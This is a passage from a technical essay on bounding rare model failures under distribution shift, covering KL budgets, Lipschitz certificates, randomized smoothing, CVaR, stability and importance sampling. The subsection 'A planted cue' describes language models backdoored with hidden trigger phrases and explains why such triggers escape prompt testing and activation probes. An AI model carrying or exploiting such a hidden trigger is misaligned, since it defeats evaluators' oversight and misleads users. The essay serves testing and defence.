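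R ln R − R + 1 ≈ η/p,

so R depends only on the ratio of the budget to the failure rate. When the two are equal, R is about 2.7. A budget of 0.1 nats equals a failure rate of 10%, but it is 100,000 times a failure rate of one in a million.

Even a small shift can exceed this limit, as it did for the chatbot in the first section. The type of request it fails on rose from 1 in 1,000,000 requests to 1 in 100, a KL divergence of only 0.082 nats. At that divergence, the expansion gives a worst-case failure rate of 0.04% using the slope alone and 2.8% when curvature is included. The exact worst case is 1%, which matches the chatbot's actual failure rate after the shift.

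The slope also exaggerates the benefit of making failures rarer. Suppose a developer reduces the failure rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²⁰. For shifts of up to 1 nat, the first-order term falls by a factor of 10 million because it is proportional to √p. The exact worst case, which matters if an attacker can shift the traffic this far, falls only by a factor of about four, from 9.5% to 2.4%. Raising the failure rate from p to q takes a shift of roughly q ln(q/p) nats, and the logarithm grows slowly as p shrinks.

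Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, studied relative changes in the probability of a rare event. They let a parameter θ of the input distribution vary, and measured the rate at which ln p changes with θ. A standard bound on this rate, based on the variance, is

√((1 − p)/p) × √F,

where F is the Fisher information of the input distribution with respect to θ. For p = 10⁻⁶, the first factor is 1,000. Dupuis and colleagues call this bound "rather useless" for rare events, because it grows without limit as p shrinks while the true relative sensitivity usually stays moderate.

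Dupuis and colleagues bound the relative sensitivity of p, the probability of a failing input, using the whole distribution of the score function, which is the derivative of each input's log probability with respect to θ. The relative sensitivity is the average score over the failing inputs. The distribution of failing inputs has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the full distribution, or 13.8 nats when p is one in a million. The relative sensitivity therefore can't exceed the highest average score among all distributions within that KL divergence of the full distribution. Dupuis and colleagues also give a square-root approximation like Lam's, but it holds when ln(1/p) is small, and so for events that are not rare.

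For example, suppose an input has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the model fails whenever the input is more than 4.75 above the mean. The failure rate, p, is one in a million. If the mean starts to rise, ln p initially increases by 4.95 per unit of increase in the mean. The variance bound on this rate is 1,000, and the newer bound is 5.26.

A local expansion can be more accurate if it uses ln p instead of p. In this example, if the mean rises by one standard deviation, failures increase from 1 to 87 per million. A second-order expansion of p predicts 18 per million, while a second-order expansion of ln p predicts 87. Taking logarithms works well here because ln p bends much less than p. But it requires a nonzero estimate of p, and a test may contain no failures from which to estimate it.

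### Inputs that testing did not include

A KL budget of any size excludes inputs outside the reference distribution's support. Thams and colleagues prove that their parametric shifts exclude them too.

Suppose that a share a of the new traffic comes from a source N that testing did not include, and that the model's failure rate on N is m_N. The overall failure rate is then

M(Q) = (1 − a)M(P) + a m_N.

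This is a straight line in a, with slope m_N − M(P). Lam gives a formula for derivatives along such mixtures, but the slope depends on m_N, which we cannot determine from the reference data.

If the model fails on one in a million familiar inputs and on half of the inputs from N, the failure rate rises to about 0.5% when N makes up 1% of traffic. That is 5,000 times the original rate. If N made up 20% of traffic and the model failed on every input from N, the failure rate would be at least 20%, more than twice the supposed worst case of 9.5% for a budget of 1 nat.

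Total variation still limits the rise in the failure rate to a, the share of new inputs. This limit assumes that the model fails on every new input, so it is reassuring only if a is tiny. The local formula for a Wasserstein budget is reliable for new inputs only if the response stays nearly linear between the original inputs and the new ones.

Thams and colleagues warn that a worst-case evaluation can create "false confidence" if the shifts the tester specified leave out important real changes.

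### Failures that never appear in the data

A failing input may be missing from the test data even if it is in the support of the reference distribution. If the failure rate is one in a million and the tester samples 10,000 inputs, the chance of seeing no failures is 99%. When the sample contains no failures, the estimated worst case is 0 at every KL budget, as the previous section explained, and so are the covariances that estimate slope and curvature. The usual standard errors are also 0, so the model appears to be safe with no uncertainty.

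In the remaining 1% of tests, the tester sees at least one failure and estimates a rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher, which is at least 100 times the true rate. Tests of this size therefore can't estimate the rate accurately.

Lam's expansion requires scores that vary. In a sample without failures, all the scores are the same, so the expansion does not justify treating the zeros as evidence of robustness.

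Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a sample average can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰ if both are far below one over the sample size. They studied how often small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with one, two or four layers would choose a particular token whose probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. Even with that many inputs, a token with probability 10⁻⁹ could be expected to appear only about four times per distribution. Sampling on this scale is feasible for very small models and single-token outputs, but would take far more computation for long answers from a large model.

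A tester who sees no failures can use an upper confidence limit for the failure rate instead of zero. If 10,000 independent inputs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. With that limit, the exact KL calculation gives a worst-case failure rate of 0.52% for shifts of up to 0.01 nats. If the actual failure rate is one in a million, the true worst case is 0.16%, so the estimate is cautious by a factor of about three. This method works without observed failures, but it doesn't cover new kinds of input.

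A continuous measure of behaviour, such as the probability of a harmful answer, may vary between inputs even when no failure occurs. It then has non-zero variance and perhaps a useful slope. But this variation helps reveal rare failures only if the probability is already higher on some of the ordinary inputs that become more common after the shift, or if it rises as inputs get closer to one that causes a failure.

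### A planted cue

Researchers can create a failure that gives almost no such warning by training a model to respond to a hidden cue. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model trained to answer simple factual questions. Users often suggest an answer in the question, and the model learns to give the correct answer regardless. But in a fraction of the training examples, a short phrase comes before the question, and the target answer agrees with the user's suggestion even when it is wrong.

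After training, the model corrects wrong suggestions in ordinary prompts but agrees with them when the phrase is present. When the phrase works, the model follows the wrong suggestion on nearly all test prompts that contain it. According to the paper, the model's ordinary behaviour does not reveal the phrase, so a tester who relied on prompts would have to guess it.

Other experiments have used longer cues with harmless effects. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), each of eight cues was three random words that switched on one behaviour, such as answering in German or in capital letters. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an eight-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a nine-token Latin phrase during its initial training. The phrase switches the output from English to French.

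A tester is very unlikely to find such cues by chance. Three words drawn at random from a list of 10,000 have one chance in 10¹² of forming a particular sequence. Real prompts are not random words, so the actual chance could be higher or lower, but few users would type an arbitrary Latin phrase by accident.

Slope and curvature can also miss a cue completely. Let x₁ be 1 if the first word of a three-word cue is in place and 0 otherwise, and define x₂ and x₃ in the same way for the other two words. An idealised model that needs the whole cue has the response

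m = x₁x₂x₃.

For an ordinary prompt, all three variables are 0, so every first and second derivative of m is zero. The only non-zero derivative is the third-order one that involves all three words. Finite changes have the same problem, because inserting any one or two of the words has no effect. For a nine-token cue, the first non-zero derivative would be ninth-order. A real network may respond weakly to part of a cue. A local test could then detect that response, but only if it happened to try some of the right words.

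A measure can miss a rare, large change even when it uses the model's internal activity. *Language-Switching Triggers* reports that simple classifiers trained on this activity identified the language as English through the middle and later layers, even when the cue was present. The activity already contained the information that would switch the output to French, but in a form the classifiers did not detect.

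### Comparing terms and taking larger steps

A common way to check a local expansion is to compare its successive terms at the size of the expected shift. If the curvature term is as large as the slope term, the shift is probably too large for the expansion to be reliable. This check works for both of the numerical examples above. On the cliff function, the curvature term at s = 1 is ten times the slope term, which is a clear warning even though both terms are tiny. For a rare failure under a KL budget, the curvature term exceeds the slope term once the budget is more than about 18 times the failure rate. At a budget of 0.01 nats, the curvature term is 24 times the slope term.

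An ordinary trend can hide this warning. Suppose the failure rate is 0.05 + 0.01s + f(s), where f is the same cliff function. At s = 1, the slope term is 0.01 and the curvature term is 0.0000004, so the expansion looks accurate. It predicts a failure rate of 6%, but the true rate is 56%.

The comparison can't detect a cue that doesn't appear in the test prompts. Suppose two models give identical answers to every prompt in a test, including the small variations, but one of them has a planted cue. The tester gets the same slope, the same curvature and the same ratio between them for both models, so any rule based on these numbers must approve both or reject both. The same is true of any other calculation from those answers, including higher derivatives. To distinguish the models, the tester needs a prompt that contains the cue or another source of information, such as the model's weights.

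Larger steps can reveal a cliff if they get close enough to it. With steps of 0.5, central differences on the cliff function predict a failure rate of 0.014% at s = 1. That is 300 times the prediction from exact derivatives, but still far below 50%. At s = 0.5 the failure rate is 0.0045%, so the tester would need about 22,000 prompts to expect one failure. With steps of 0.9, the prediction rises to 14%, but the measured failure rate at s = 0.9 is already 12%.

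Testing larger steps away from the original input, as with Taleb and Douady's wider ranges, lets a tester check for abrupt shifts in behavior instead of assuming there are none, but only as far as the tests go and only in the directions tried. Prompts can vary in far too many directions to test them all, and a large step in the wrong direction gets no closer to the cue that triggers the shift than a small one does.

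### Guaranteed smoothness

A function F is Lipschitz with constant L if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. This guarantee of smoothness limits the slope at every input and in every direction. The size of the gradient at a single input gives only a lower bound on L.

For a classifier, this turns the lead into a safe distance. CLEVER used the same reasoning but had to estimate the steepest slope from samples. If an input moves by a Euclidean distance r, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 × Lr, so the answer can't change while r is below

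lead / (√2 × L).

Brau and colleagues compared ResNet-56 with a network designed to have L = 1. On the same CIFAR-10 image, the second network's lead was only 0.34, 30 times smaller than ResNet-56's, but its answer was guaranteed not to change within a distance of about 0.24. ResNet-56's lead vanished at less than a third of that distance.

A Lipschitz bound supports the no-cliff premise only if L is small. The cliff function is also Lipschitz, with L = 5. If its failure rate starts close to zero, the bound guarantees a rate below 1% only up to about s = 0.002. That range is too small to be of much use, so developers have to build a low L into the network and train it to produce large leads.

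The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the layers, but in an ordinary network the result is enormous. For instance, 50 layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 640 million. Networks with guarantees therefore use layers whose constants are at most 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to two billion parameters on ImageNet. The table shows ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy, which is the share of images the network classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change within the stated distance alters the answer. The researchers trained a separate network for each distance.

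| Guaranteed distance | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a distance of 1, these networks improved on earlier Lipschitz methods by 8 percentage points. That distance is still small, because spreading it evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels changes each colour value by only about two thirds of one brightness level.

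Language models are harder to bound. A transformer's attention layer computes a weight for each token from products of token vectors, then multiplies the vectors by those weights. Brau and colleagues explain that the slope of such a layer has no upper limit, so standard attention is not Lipschitz. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) bounded a 145-million-parameter language model by changing its architecture. With a bound of 10, the model reached 21.2% accuracy and a loss of 5.05, compared with 3.28 for the baseline. Matching the baseline's performance raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. The model's actual slopes could be far smaller, but a bound this large provides no useful guarantee.

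Randomised smoothing avoids the need to analyse the network's layers. It adds normally distributed noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. The majority answer can't change within a distance of

(σ/2) × [Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)],

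where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz guarantee, with a constant that depends only on σ. The original classifier can have as many cliffs as it likes.

Suppose a classifier is always right when s is below 1 and always wrong above it. Its slope and curvature at s = 0 are both zero. With σ = 0.5, noise pushes 2.3% of copies past s = 1, so p_A is 0.977 and p_B is 0.023. The formula gives a guaranteed distance of 1, exactly where the failures begin. With σ = 0.1, almost no copies would get that far. If all of 100,000 copies gave the right answer, the standard method would use a lower confidence limit for p_A instead of 1, which gives a guaranteed distance of about 0.38 at 99.9% confidence. Smoothing therefore allows for unseen failures within its range, because observing no failures can't produce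 an unlimited guarantee.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, not to the original classifier, so whoever deploys the model has to use the vote. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a guarantee requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input. The original classifier also usually needs training on noisy inputs, which lowers its accuracy on clean inputs, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). For text, *CluCERT* (2025) describes the use of smoothing as still limited, partly because running a large language model so many times takes a lot of compute.

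Errors in the software can also invalidate a guarantee. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues formally checked the code for one Lipschitz method. The code could certify 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as robust within a certain distance, even though attacks within that distance caused failures on more than the remaining 1.58%. Another risk is that a common way of calculating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping the calculation early makes L too small and the guaranteed distance too large.

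A correct guarantee ensures only that an answer is stable. If the model is confidently wrong about an input, the guarantee means it is also wrong about everything nearby. But the guarantee applies to all inputs within its distance, including those that nobody tested and those outside the old support. It therefore partly addresses the problems with the premises about familiar inputs and visible failures, as well as the one about cliffs.

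Brau and colleagues mention work that measures the distance between texts by the number of edits and derives Lipschitz guarantees from it. In principle, if such a guarantee covered insertions of up to three words, no planted three-word cue could change the model's answer to a given prompt. But the answer also couldn't change when a user inserted the word "not". A tester therefore can't demand stability against every short cue without also demanding it against edits that should change the answer.

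## Measures of exposure to large shifts

Three measures of tail exposure start from something large, such as a rare group of cases, a big shift or an intolerable average loss, and work out the worst outcome consistent with it. They don't use slopes or curvature in the input, so an abrupt jump in the response doesn't invalidate them. As before, a higher score m is worse.

How bad is the worst fraction α of cases? Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from portfolio management, is the average score over that fraction:

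CVaR = min over t of {t + E[max(m − t, 0)]/α}.

The minimum occurs where t separates the worst fraction α from the rest. Suppose eight of ten equally likely cases have a loss of 0, one has a loss of 4 and one has a loss of 10. The worst 20% have an average loss of 7, and with t = 4 the formula gives 4 + 0.6/0.2 = 7.

How bad can the average become within a shift budget? Distributionally robust evaluation finds the highest M(Q) among all distributions Q within a chosen distance of P. The expansion in √η applied only to small KL budgets, but the limit from which it came holds for any budget η:

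worst M(Q) = min over β > 0 of [η + ψ(β)]/β, where ψ(β) = ln E[e^(βm)].

How large a shift does it take to push the average to a threshold y? Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call the answer a system's stability:

I(y) = min KL(Q, P) over all Q with M(Q) ≥ y = max over β ≥ 0 of [βy − ψ(β)].

Stability and robust evaluation with a KL budget describe the same curve. If the worst average within η nats is y, then the smallest shift that brings the average to y is η nats, and the worst distribution is the same in both cases.

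Namkoong and colleagues prefer to fix the threshold because engineers can usually say what loss would be intolerable but rarely know how many nats of shift to expect. They compare this with the argument that smoking causes lung cancer, which convinced people partly because an unrecorded factor would have needed an unrealistically strong effect to account for the data. But the result is still a number of nats, so someone has to judge whether a shift of that size is realistic, unless the aim is only to compare two systems.

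### CVaR as a worst case over shifts

CVaR, the average score over the worst fraction α of the reference distribution P, is also the worst average under any shift to a distribution Q that makes no input more than 1/α times as likely, so that Q(x) ≤ P(x)/α. The shift that raises the average most multiplies the probability of the highest-scoring inputs by 1/α, then does the same for the next highest, until the probabilities add up to 1. These inputs had a total probability of α under P, so the new average is the average over the worst fraction α. For example, CVaR over the worst 1% is the worst average under any shift that makes no input more than 100 times as likely.

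*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) describes the same shifts as groups of people or cases. A distribution stays within the cap exactly when it describes a group that makes up at least a fraction α of the reference population. The paper also sets a maximum acceptable loss, as the stability measure does, and finds the smallest group size at which the worst group's loss stays within that limit. A smaller size means a more robust model.

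### One failure in a million

The chatbot in the earlier example fails on one request in a million. Its worst 1% of requests include every failure, but failures make up only 0.000001/0.01 of that group, so CVaR over the worst 1% is 10⁻⁴. The other 99.99% of requests in the group get good answers. CVaR reaches 100% only when α is one in a million or smaller.

Raising the failure rate to 1% takes a shift of at least 0.082 nats, the same size as the traffic change in the first section. The table also includes a failure that is a million times rarer.

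| Measure | Fails 1 time in 10⁶ | Fails 1 time in 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR over the worst 1% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Smallest group size with a failure rate of at most 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Worst failure rate within 1 nat | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Stability at a failure rate of 1% | 0.082 nats | 0.220 nats |

CVaR improves by a factor of a million, but stability improves by a factor of less than three. The necessary shift grows only with the logarithm of the failure's rarity, so each tenfold reduction in the original failure rate adds 0.01 × ln 10 = 0.023 nats to the shift.

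Extreme rarity therefore adds little stability against a targeted shift, because a person who knows the failing request can send it as often as they like. For accidental shifts, KL divergence may understate the benefit of rarity, because an event is more likely to become 10,000 times as common by chance than 10 billion times as common. Rarer failures may also be harder for an attacker to find, which none of these measures reflects.

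A cap and a KL budget can give very different worst-case failure rates. A shift that makes nothing more than 100 times as likely has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But a KL budget of 4.6 nats also allows many shifts that exceed the cap. For the chatbot that fails one time in a million, replacing the cap with this budget raises the worst failure rate from 0.01% to 38%.

### Estimating stability at high thresholds

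These calculations assume that the tester knows the failure rate. If a sample contains no failures, the estimated stability is infinite at every threshold above zero. The previous section's 10,000 requests without a failure gave an upper confidence limit of 0.03%. If the failure rate is at that limit, raising it to 1% takes a shift of at least 0.025 nats, compared with 0.082 if the true rate is one in a million. The logarithm's slow growth helps the tester here, because overestimating the failure rate 300-fold lowers the estimated stability by a factor of only about three.

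Estimation is harder when scores have no upper limit, as with costs or waiting times. Namkoong and colleagues studied non-negative costs with tails that shrink roughly like e^(−σt), where a larger σ means a lighter tail. They asked how fast the error in the best possible estimate of I(y) can shrink with n observations when that estimate has to work for every distribution in the class. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the error shrinks in proportion to

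n^(−1/2) if σy < 2a, and n^(−a/(σy)) if σy ≥ 2a,

where a is a constant between ½ and 1 that describes the class. For moderate thresholds, four times as much data halves the error, as with an ordinary average. With a = 0.9 and σy = 9, the exponent is −0.1, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data.

This happens because the formula for stability averages e^(βm), and a higher threshold requires a larger β. If β is large enough, the variance of e^(βm) can be infinite, and the few largest observations then dominate the estimate. A better estimator can't solve the problem. To prove this, Namkoong and colleagues constructed two distributions that differ mainly at costs so high that a sample of size n will probably not distinguish them. Their stabilities still differ by about the amount in the formula. The proof also assumes that every distribution in the class has the same σ.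 Without that assumption, the error may shrink no faster than 1/ln n, so going from a thousand observations to a million would only halve it.

Moderate thresholds can still be useful for comparing systems. In one simulation, Namkoong and colleagues modeled a single server handling three types of job, with a cost that grew as the square of the time each job spent in the system. A policy trained by deep reinforcement learning had an average cost of 1,869, slightly lower than the 1,904 for a simple rule that weighs the cost of delay against the speed of service. At a threshold of about twice the trained policy's average cost, the simple rule was slightly more stable, at 0.236 nats compared with 0.225. The gap widened at higher thresholds, and the simple rule was also more robust in simulations of five shifts, such as a sudden rise in arrivals.

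They also trained three models on a 2015 health survey of low-income Americans to predict whether each person had seen a doctor in the past two weeks. The stability figures cover only shifts in a list of core characteristics, such as education and employment, and use an error threshold of 44%.

| Model | Error in 2015 | Stability (nats) | Accuracy in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.9% | 0.64 | Fell substantially |
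| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 | Stayed steady |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 | Stayed steady |

Stability correctly singled out LightGBM, which had the lowest error in 2015. It relied heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, and the distribution of that number later changed. But the random forest's stability was much closer to LightGBM's than to logistic regression's, even though the random forest and logistic regression performed similarly in later years. Namkoong and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

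### The worst subpopulation

CVaR over individual cases can fail to distinguish random errors from errors concentrated in one group. Suppose one classifier makes mistakes on a random 10% of people, and another on everyone over 80, who make up 10% of the population. CVaR over the worst 10% of cases is 100% for both, but a change in the population's age distribution could raise only the second classifier's error rate. Li and colleagues therefore average the loss over people with the same attributes, such as age, and apply CVaR to those averages. This gives 10% for the first classifier and 100% for the second. The attributes can be continuous, and the tester doesn't have to list the groups in advance, which helps when the model does worst on people with a particular combination of age, race and income.

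On data from 4,788 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues found that the error in predicted doses for the worst 5% was as much as six times the average. They also compared four classifiers of land use in satellite images, first on images from before 2014 and then on images from 2016 to 2018. On the older images, a model called DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, 2.44. A model based on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, averaged 2.78 but had the lowest loss on the worst subpopulations. On the later images, the CLIP model's average loss was 2.84 and DenseNet IRM's was 2.94, and the gap was much larger for images from Africa (3.08 and 4.46). Comparing losses on the worst subpopulations had therefore identified the better model without any later data, though this was not a blind prediction, because earlier work had already suggested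 that CLIP was robust.

A shift in every attribute at once can be unrealistic. A new testing policy, for example, doesn't change patients' ages. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) let the tester name some variables that may change and others whose distribution must stay the same. Their method finds the worst subpopulation of a chosen size that meets this condition. To study a change in test orders, they keep the distribution of demographics and disease fixed.

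Subbaswamy and colleagues estimated the worst-case accuracy of a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using data from 10,000 emergency patients at one hospital. That hospital tested 11% of its patients, and a second hospital with similar patients tested 23%. The worst subpopulation with a testing rate of 23% made up 39% of the sample, and the model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that subpopulation. This result is encouraging, but it was not a demanding test, because accuracy fell only slightly and the researchers chose the 39% using the second hospital's testing rate. Accuracy is also a crude measure here, because sepsis affects only 2.1% of patients and a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time.

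Both methods have to predict the loss from a person's attributes before they can find the worst group, and both correct for errors in that prediction. Li and colleagues argue that the correction by Subbaswamy and colleagues mishandles errors in t, the cut-off for the worst group, and that the proof behind it is wrong. Even if the proof needs repair, the practical effect may be small, because the true cut-off minimises the formula for CVaR and so a small error in t changes the result only at second order.

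Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that estimates for small groups require large datasets. They also warn that a smooth prediction of the loss can average away a small region where the loss is high, which makes the model look safer than it is.

### Can a 20% subpopulation be implausible?

Thams and colleagues show that a subpopulation as large as 20% can correspond to an extreme shift. In their laboratory-testing example, doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. The worst 20% subpopulation keeps the proportions of sick and healthy patients fixed, but within each group it can make being tested, or not being tested, up to five times as likely. Untested patients are 27% of the sick, and tested patients are 27% of the healthy. Five times 27% is more than 100%, so the subpopulation can consist entirely of these patients. The table shows how the worst case changes with the size of the subpopulation.

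| Size of subpopulation | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 73% | 0.54 |
| 80% | 34% | 66% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 54% | 46% | 0.78 |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 1.20 |

Even at 50%, the worst case is a hospital that tests healthy patients more often than sick ones. A new testing policy is expected to usually move the testing rates for both groups in the same direction, but a cap on probability ratios can't encode that expectation. The parametric shifts of Thams and colleagues can encode it, but the tester has to specify it.

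Li and colleagues suggest basing the size on the smallest group that matters. In the warfarin data, the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5%. A size chosen this way has a clear meaning if the aim is to ensure good results for every group of that size. But it gives no reason to think another hospital's patients would resemble the worst 5%, so the objection still applies to forecasts.

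The objection also weakens bad results more than good ones. A model that does well on its worst 20% subpopulation will do well under every milder shift of the same kind, plausible or not. But a bad result may reflect only a policy that no hospital would adopt, and the tester has to look at who is in the subpopulation to find out. Thams and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary.

### The Fragility Index

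Another way to avoid choosing a shift size is to allow more harm from larger shifts. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Understanding Risk and Improving Generalization*, do this for confident mistakes. Their ranking error ε is the score a classifier gives to a negative case minus the score it gives to a positive one, so a large positive ε means a confident mistake. Given a target τ and a distance D, the Fragility Index is the smallest k ≥ 0 for which

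E_Q[ε] ≤ τ + k D(Q, P) for every distribution Q.

In their example, two classifiers both give scores of 0.6 and 0.9 to two positive cases. Classifier A gives 0.2 and 0.7 to two negative cases, and classifier B gives 0.1 and 0.8. Each has an accuracy of 75%, ranks three of the four positive-negative pairs correctly and has an average ranking error of −0.3. But B's one wrong ranking is off by 0.2, compared with 0.1 for A. If shifts reweight the four pairs, with KL divergence as D and τ set to zero, the index is 0.073 for A and 0.163 for B.

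With KL divergence, the index equals the largest value of (y − τ)/I(y) over all thresholds y above τ, provided the reference average is below τ. The index therefore combines stability at every threshold into one number, but readers can't tell from it whether a small or a large shift determined its value. Two models with the same index can be vulnerable to very different shifts.

Yang and colleagues report that training classifiers to keep the index low reduced confident mistakes on medical diagnosis tasks while keeping accuracy competitive. It also lowered costs in a simulated workflow shared by doctors and an AI system, which is partly expected because they prove a link between the index and operating cost. CVaR is also a worst case over shifts, so it differs from the index less than they suggest when they say that measures such as CVaR rely on the observed distribution.

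### Worst-case CVaR

*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) uses worst-case CVaR, the highest CVaR under any input distribution with a given mean and covariance. For a loss that is linear in the input, it lies √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations above the mean. With α = 20% that is 2 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 for a normal distribution. With α = 1% it is almost 10, compared with 2.7, so distributions with the same mean and covariance can differ greatly in the far tail.

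Kishida verifies a network by writing quadratic inequalities for its inputs, its units and the safe outputs, then looking for a combination of these inequalities that proves the outputs safe. Because CVaR can't decrease when every loss increases, a bound on the inputs' tail also gives a bound on the outputs' tail.

Kishida tested a small network that classified images of handwritten digits, using inputs generated from six distributions with the mean and covariance of real images of the digit 6. The margin was the score for "6" minus the best other score. In the worst 20% of cases (α = 20%), it averaged 6.45 for uniformly distributed inputs, 4.28 for normally distributed ones, and −0.09 for inputs from Student's t-distribution, which has heavy tails. The network still classified 94% of the inputs from the t-distribution correctly.

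The negative figure seems to conflict with Kishida's expectation that the safety condition would hold for all six distributions. It may not contradict it, because the condition concerns a quadratic function of the scores and not the margin itself. But the experiment doesn't confirm that the network is safe under heavy-tailed inputs. The method also scales poorly, because its central matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit, plus one. The matrix has 97 rows for this network and would need vastly more for a modern language model.

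### Which shifts each measure admits

| Measure | The tester chooses | Shifts admitted | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | Fraction α | Any that makes nothing more than 1/α times as likely | No |
| Worst subpopulation with fixed variables | Size and variables | As for CVaR, but only in the chosen variables | No |
| Robust evaluation, KL | Budget η | Any within η nats | No |
| Stability | Threshold y | Any with finite KL divergence | No |
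| Fragility Index | Target τ and distance D | Any, with more harm allowed at greater distances | Depends on D |
| Worst-case CVaR | Fraction α, mean and covariance | Any that keeps the mean and covariance | Yes |

Subbaswamy and colleagues illustrate the limit on new inputs with a hospital example. Data from an emergency department can't show how a model will perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never occur in an emergency department.

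Namkoong and colleagues consider the limit less serious for stability, because they apply KL divergence to the scores, not the inputs. A new kind of request that the chatbot fails on has the same score as an old failure, so the 0.082 nats also covers traffic in which new requests cause the failures. But even a tester who knew exactly which new requests were coming would have to run the model on them to find out how far the scores had shifted.

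Worst-case CVaR allows for unseen inputs, but it excludes even a tiny change in the mean. If 1% of traffic starts coming from a new source, the mean and covariance will usually change, and the guarantee will no longer apply.

Robust evaluation with a Wasserstein budget allows both new inputs and a new mean. For a budget r on the average distance moved,

worst M(Q) = min over λ ≥ 0 of {λr + E[max over x′ of (m(x′) − λd(x, x′))]},

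where d is the distance between inputs. The difficulty is the inner maximum, which requires a search around every test input x for the most harmful x′. If a planted phrase makes the model fail, and adding it moves a prompt by a distance d, a budget of r can raise the failure rate by r/d. A tester whose search misses the phrase will calculate a rise of zero.

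## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to sample

The measures in the previous section all depend on a failure rate, and plain sampling limits how low a rate a tester can establish. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

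To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs three million trials without a failure. Estimating the rate takes even more trials, because the relative standard error is about one over the square root of the number of failures seen. Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 failures, which would require about 100 million trials at a rate of one in a million.

A rare failure can come from a rare input. It can also come from a rare answer to an ordinary input, because chatbots usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small chat models with safety training on 313 harmful requests. For each model and request, it compared the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token with 10,000 random answers.

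| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column depends heavily on the accuracy of the automatic judge that labelled the answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests at least once even if every answer were harmless. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B suggest that the judge was more accurate than this, at least on their answers, but some of the flagged requests could still be false alarms.

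### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let P be the distribution of interest.

1. Choose another distribution Q that makes failures more likely.
2. Draw n inputs from Q and run the model on them.
3. Give each failure a weight of P(x)/Q(x), and give everything else zero.
4. Average the n results.

Suppose one type of request makes up 1 in 10,000 requests, and the model fails on 1% of those and never on anything else. The overall failure rate is one in a million. A tester draws 10,000 requests, half of them of this type, and sees about 50 failures. The tester weights each failure by the type's usual share of requests divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is then 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 14%. With plain sampling, the tester would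 have to draw 50 million requests to see as many failures.

The method is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average, as long as Q gives some probability to every failing input. But an unbiased estimate can still be too low nearly every time. Suppose the model also fails on one in a million of all other requests, which doubles the true rate. The tester draws only 5,000 of these other requests, so 99.5% of tests miss the second kind of failure and give an estimate of about one in a million, half the true rate, with a small standard error. In the other 0.5%, a single failure with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate to around 200 in a million, which brings the average over many tests up to the true rate.

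The best possible Q would assign probability only to failing inputs, in proportion to their original probabilities. Every draw would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate, but constructing this Q would require already knowing that rate.

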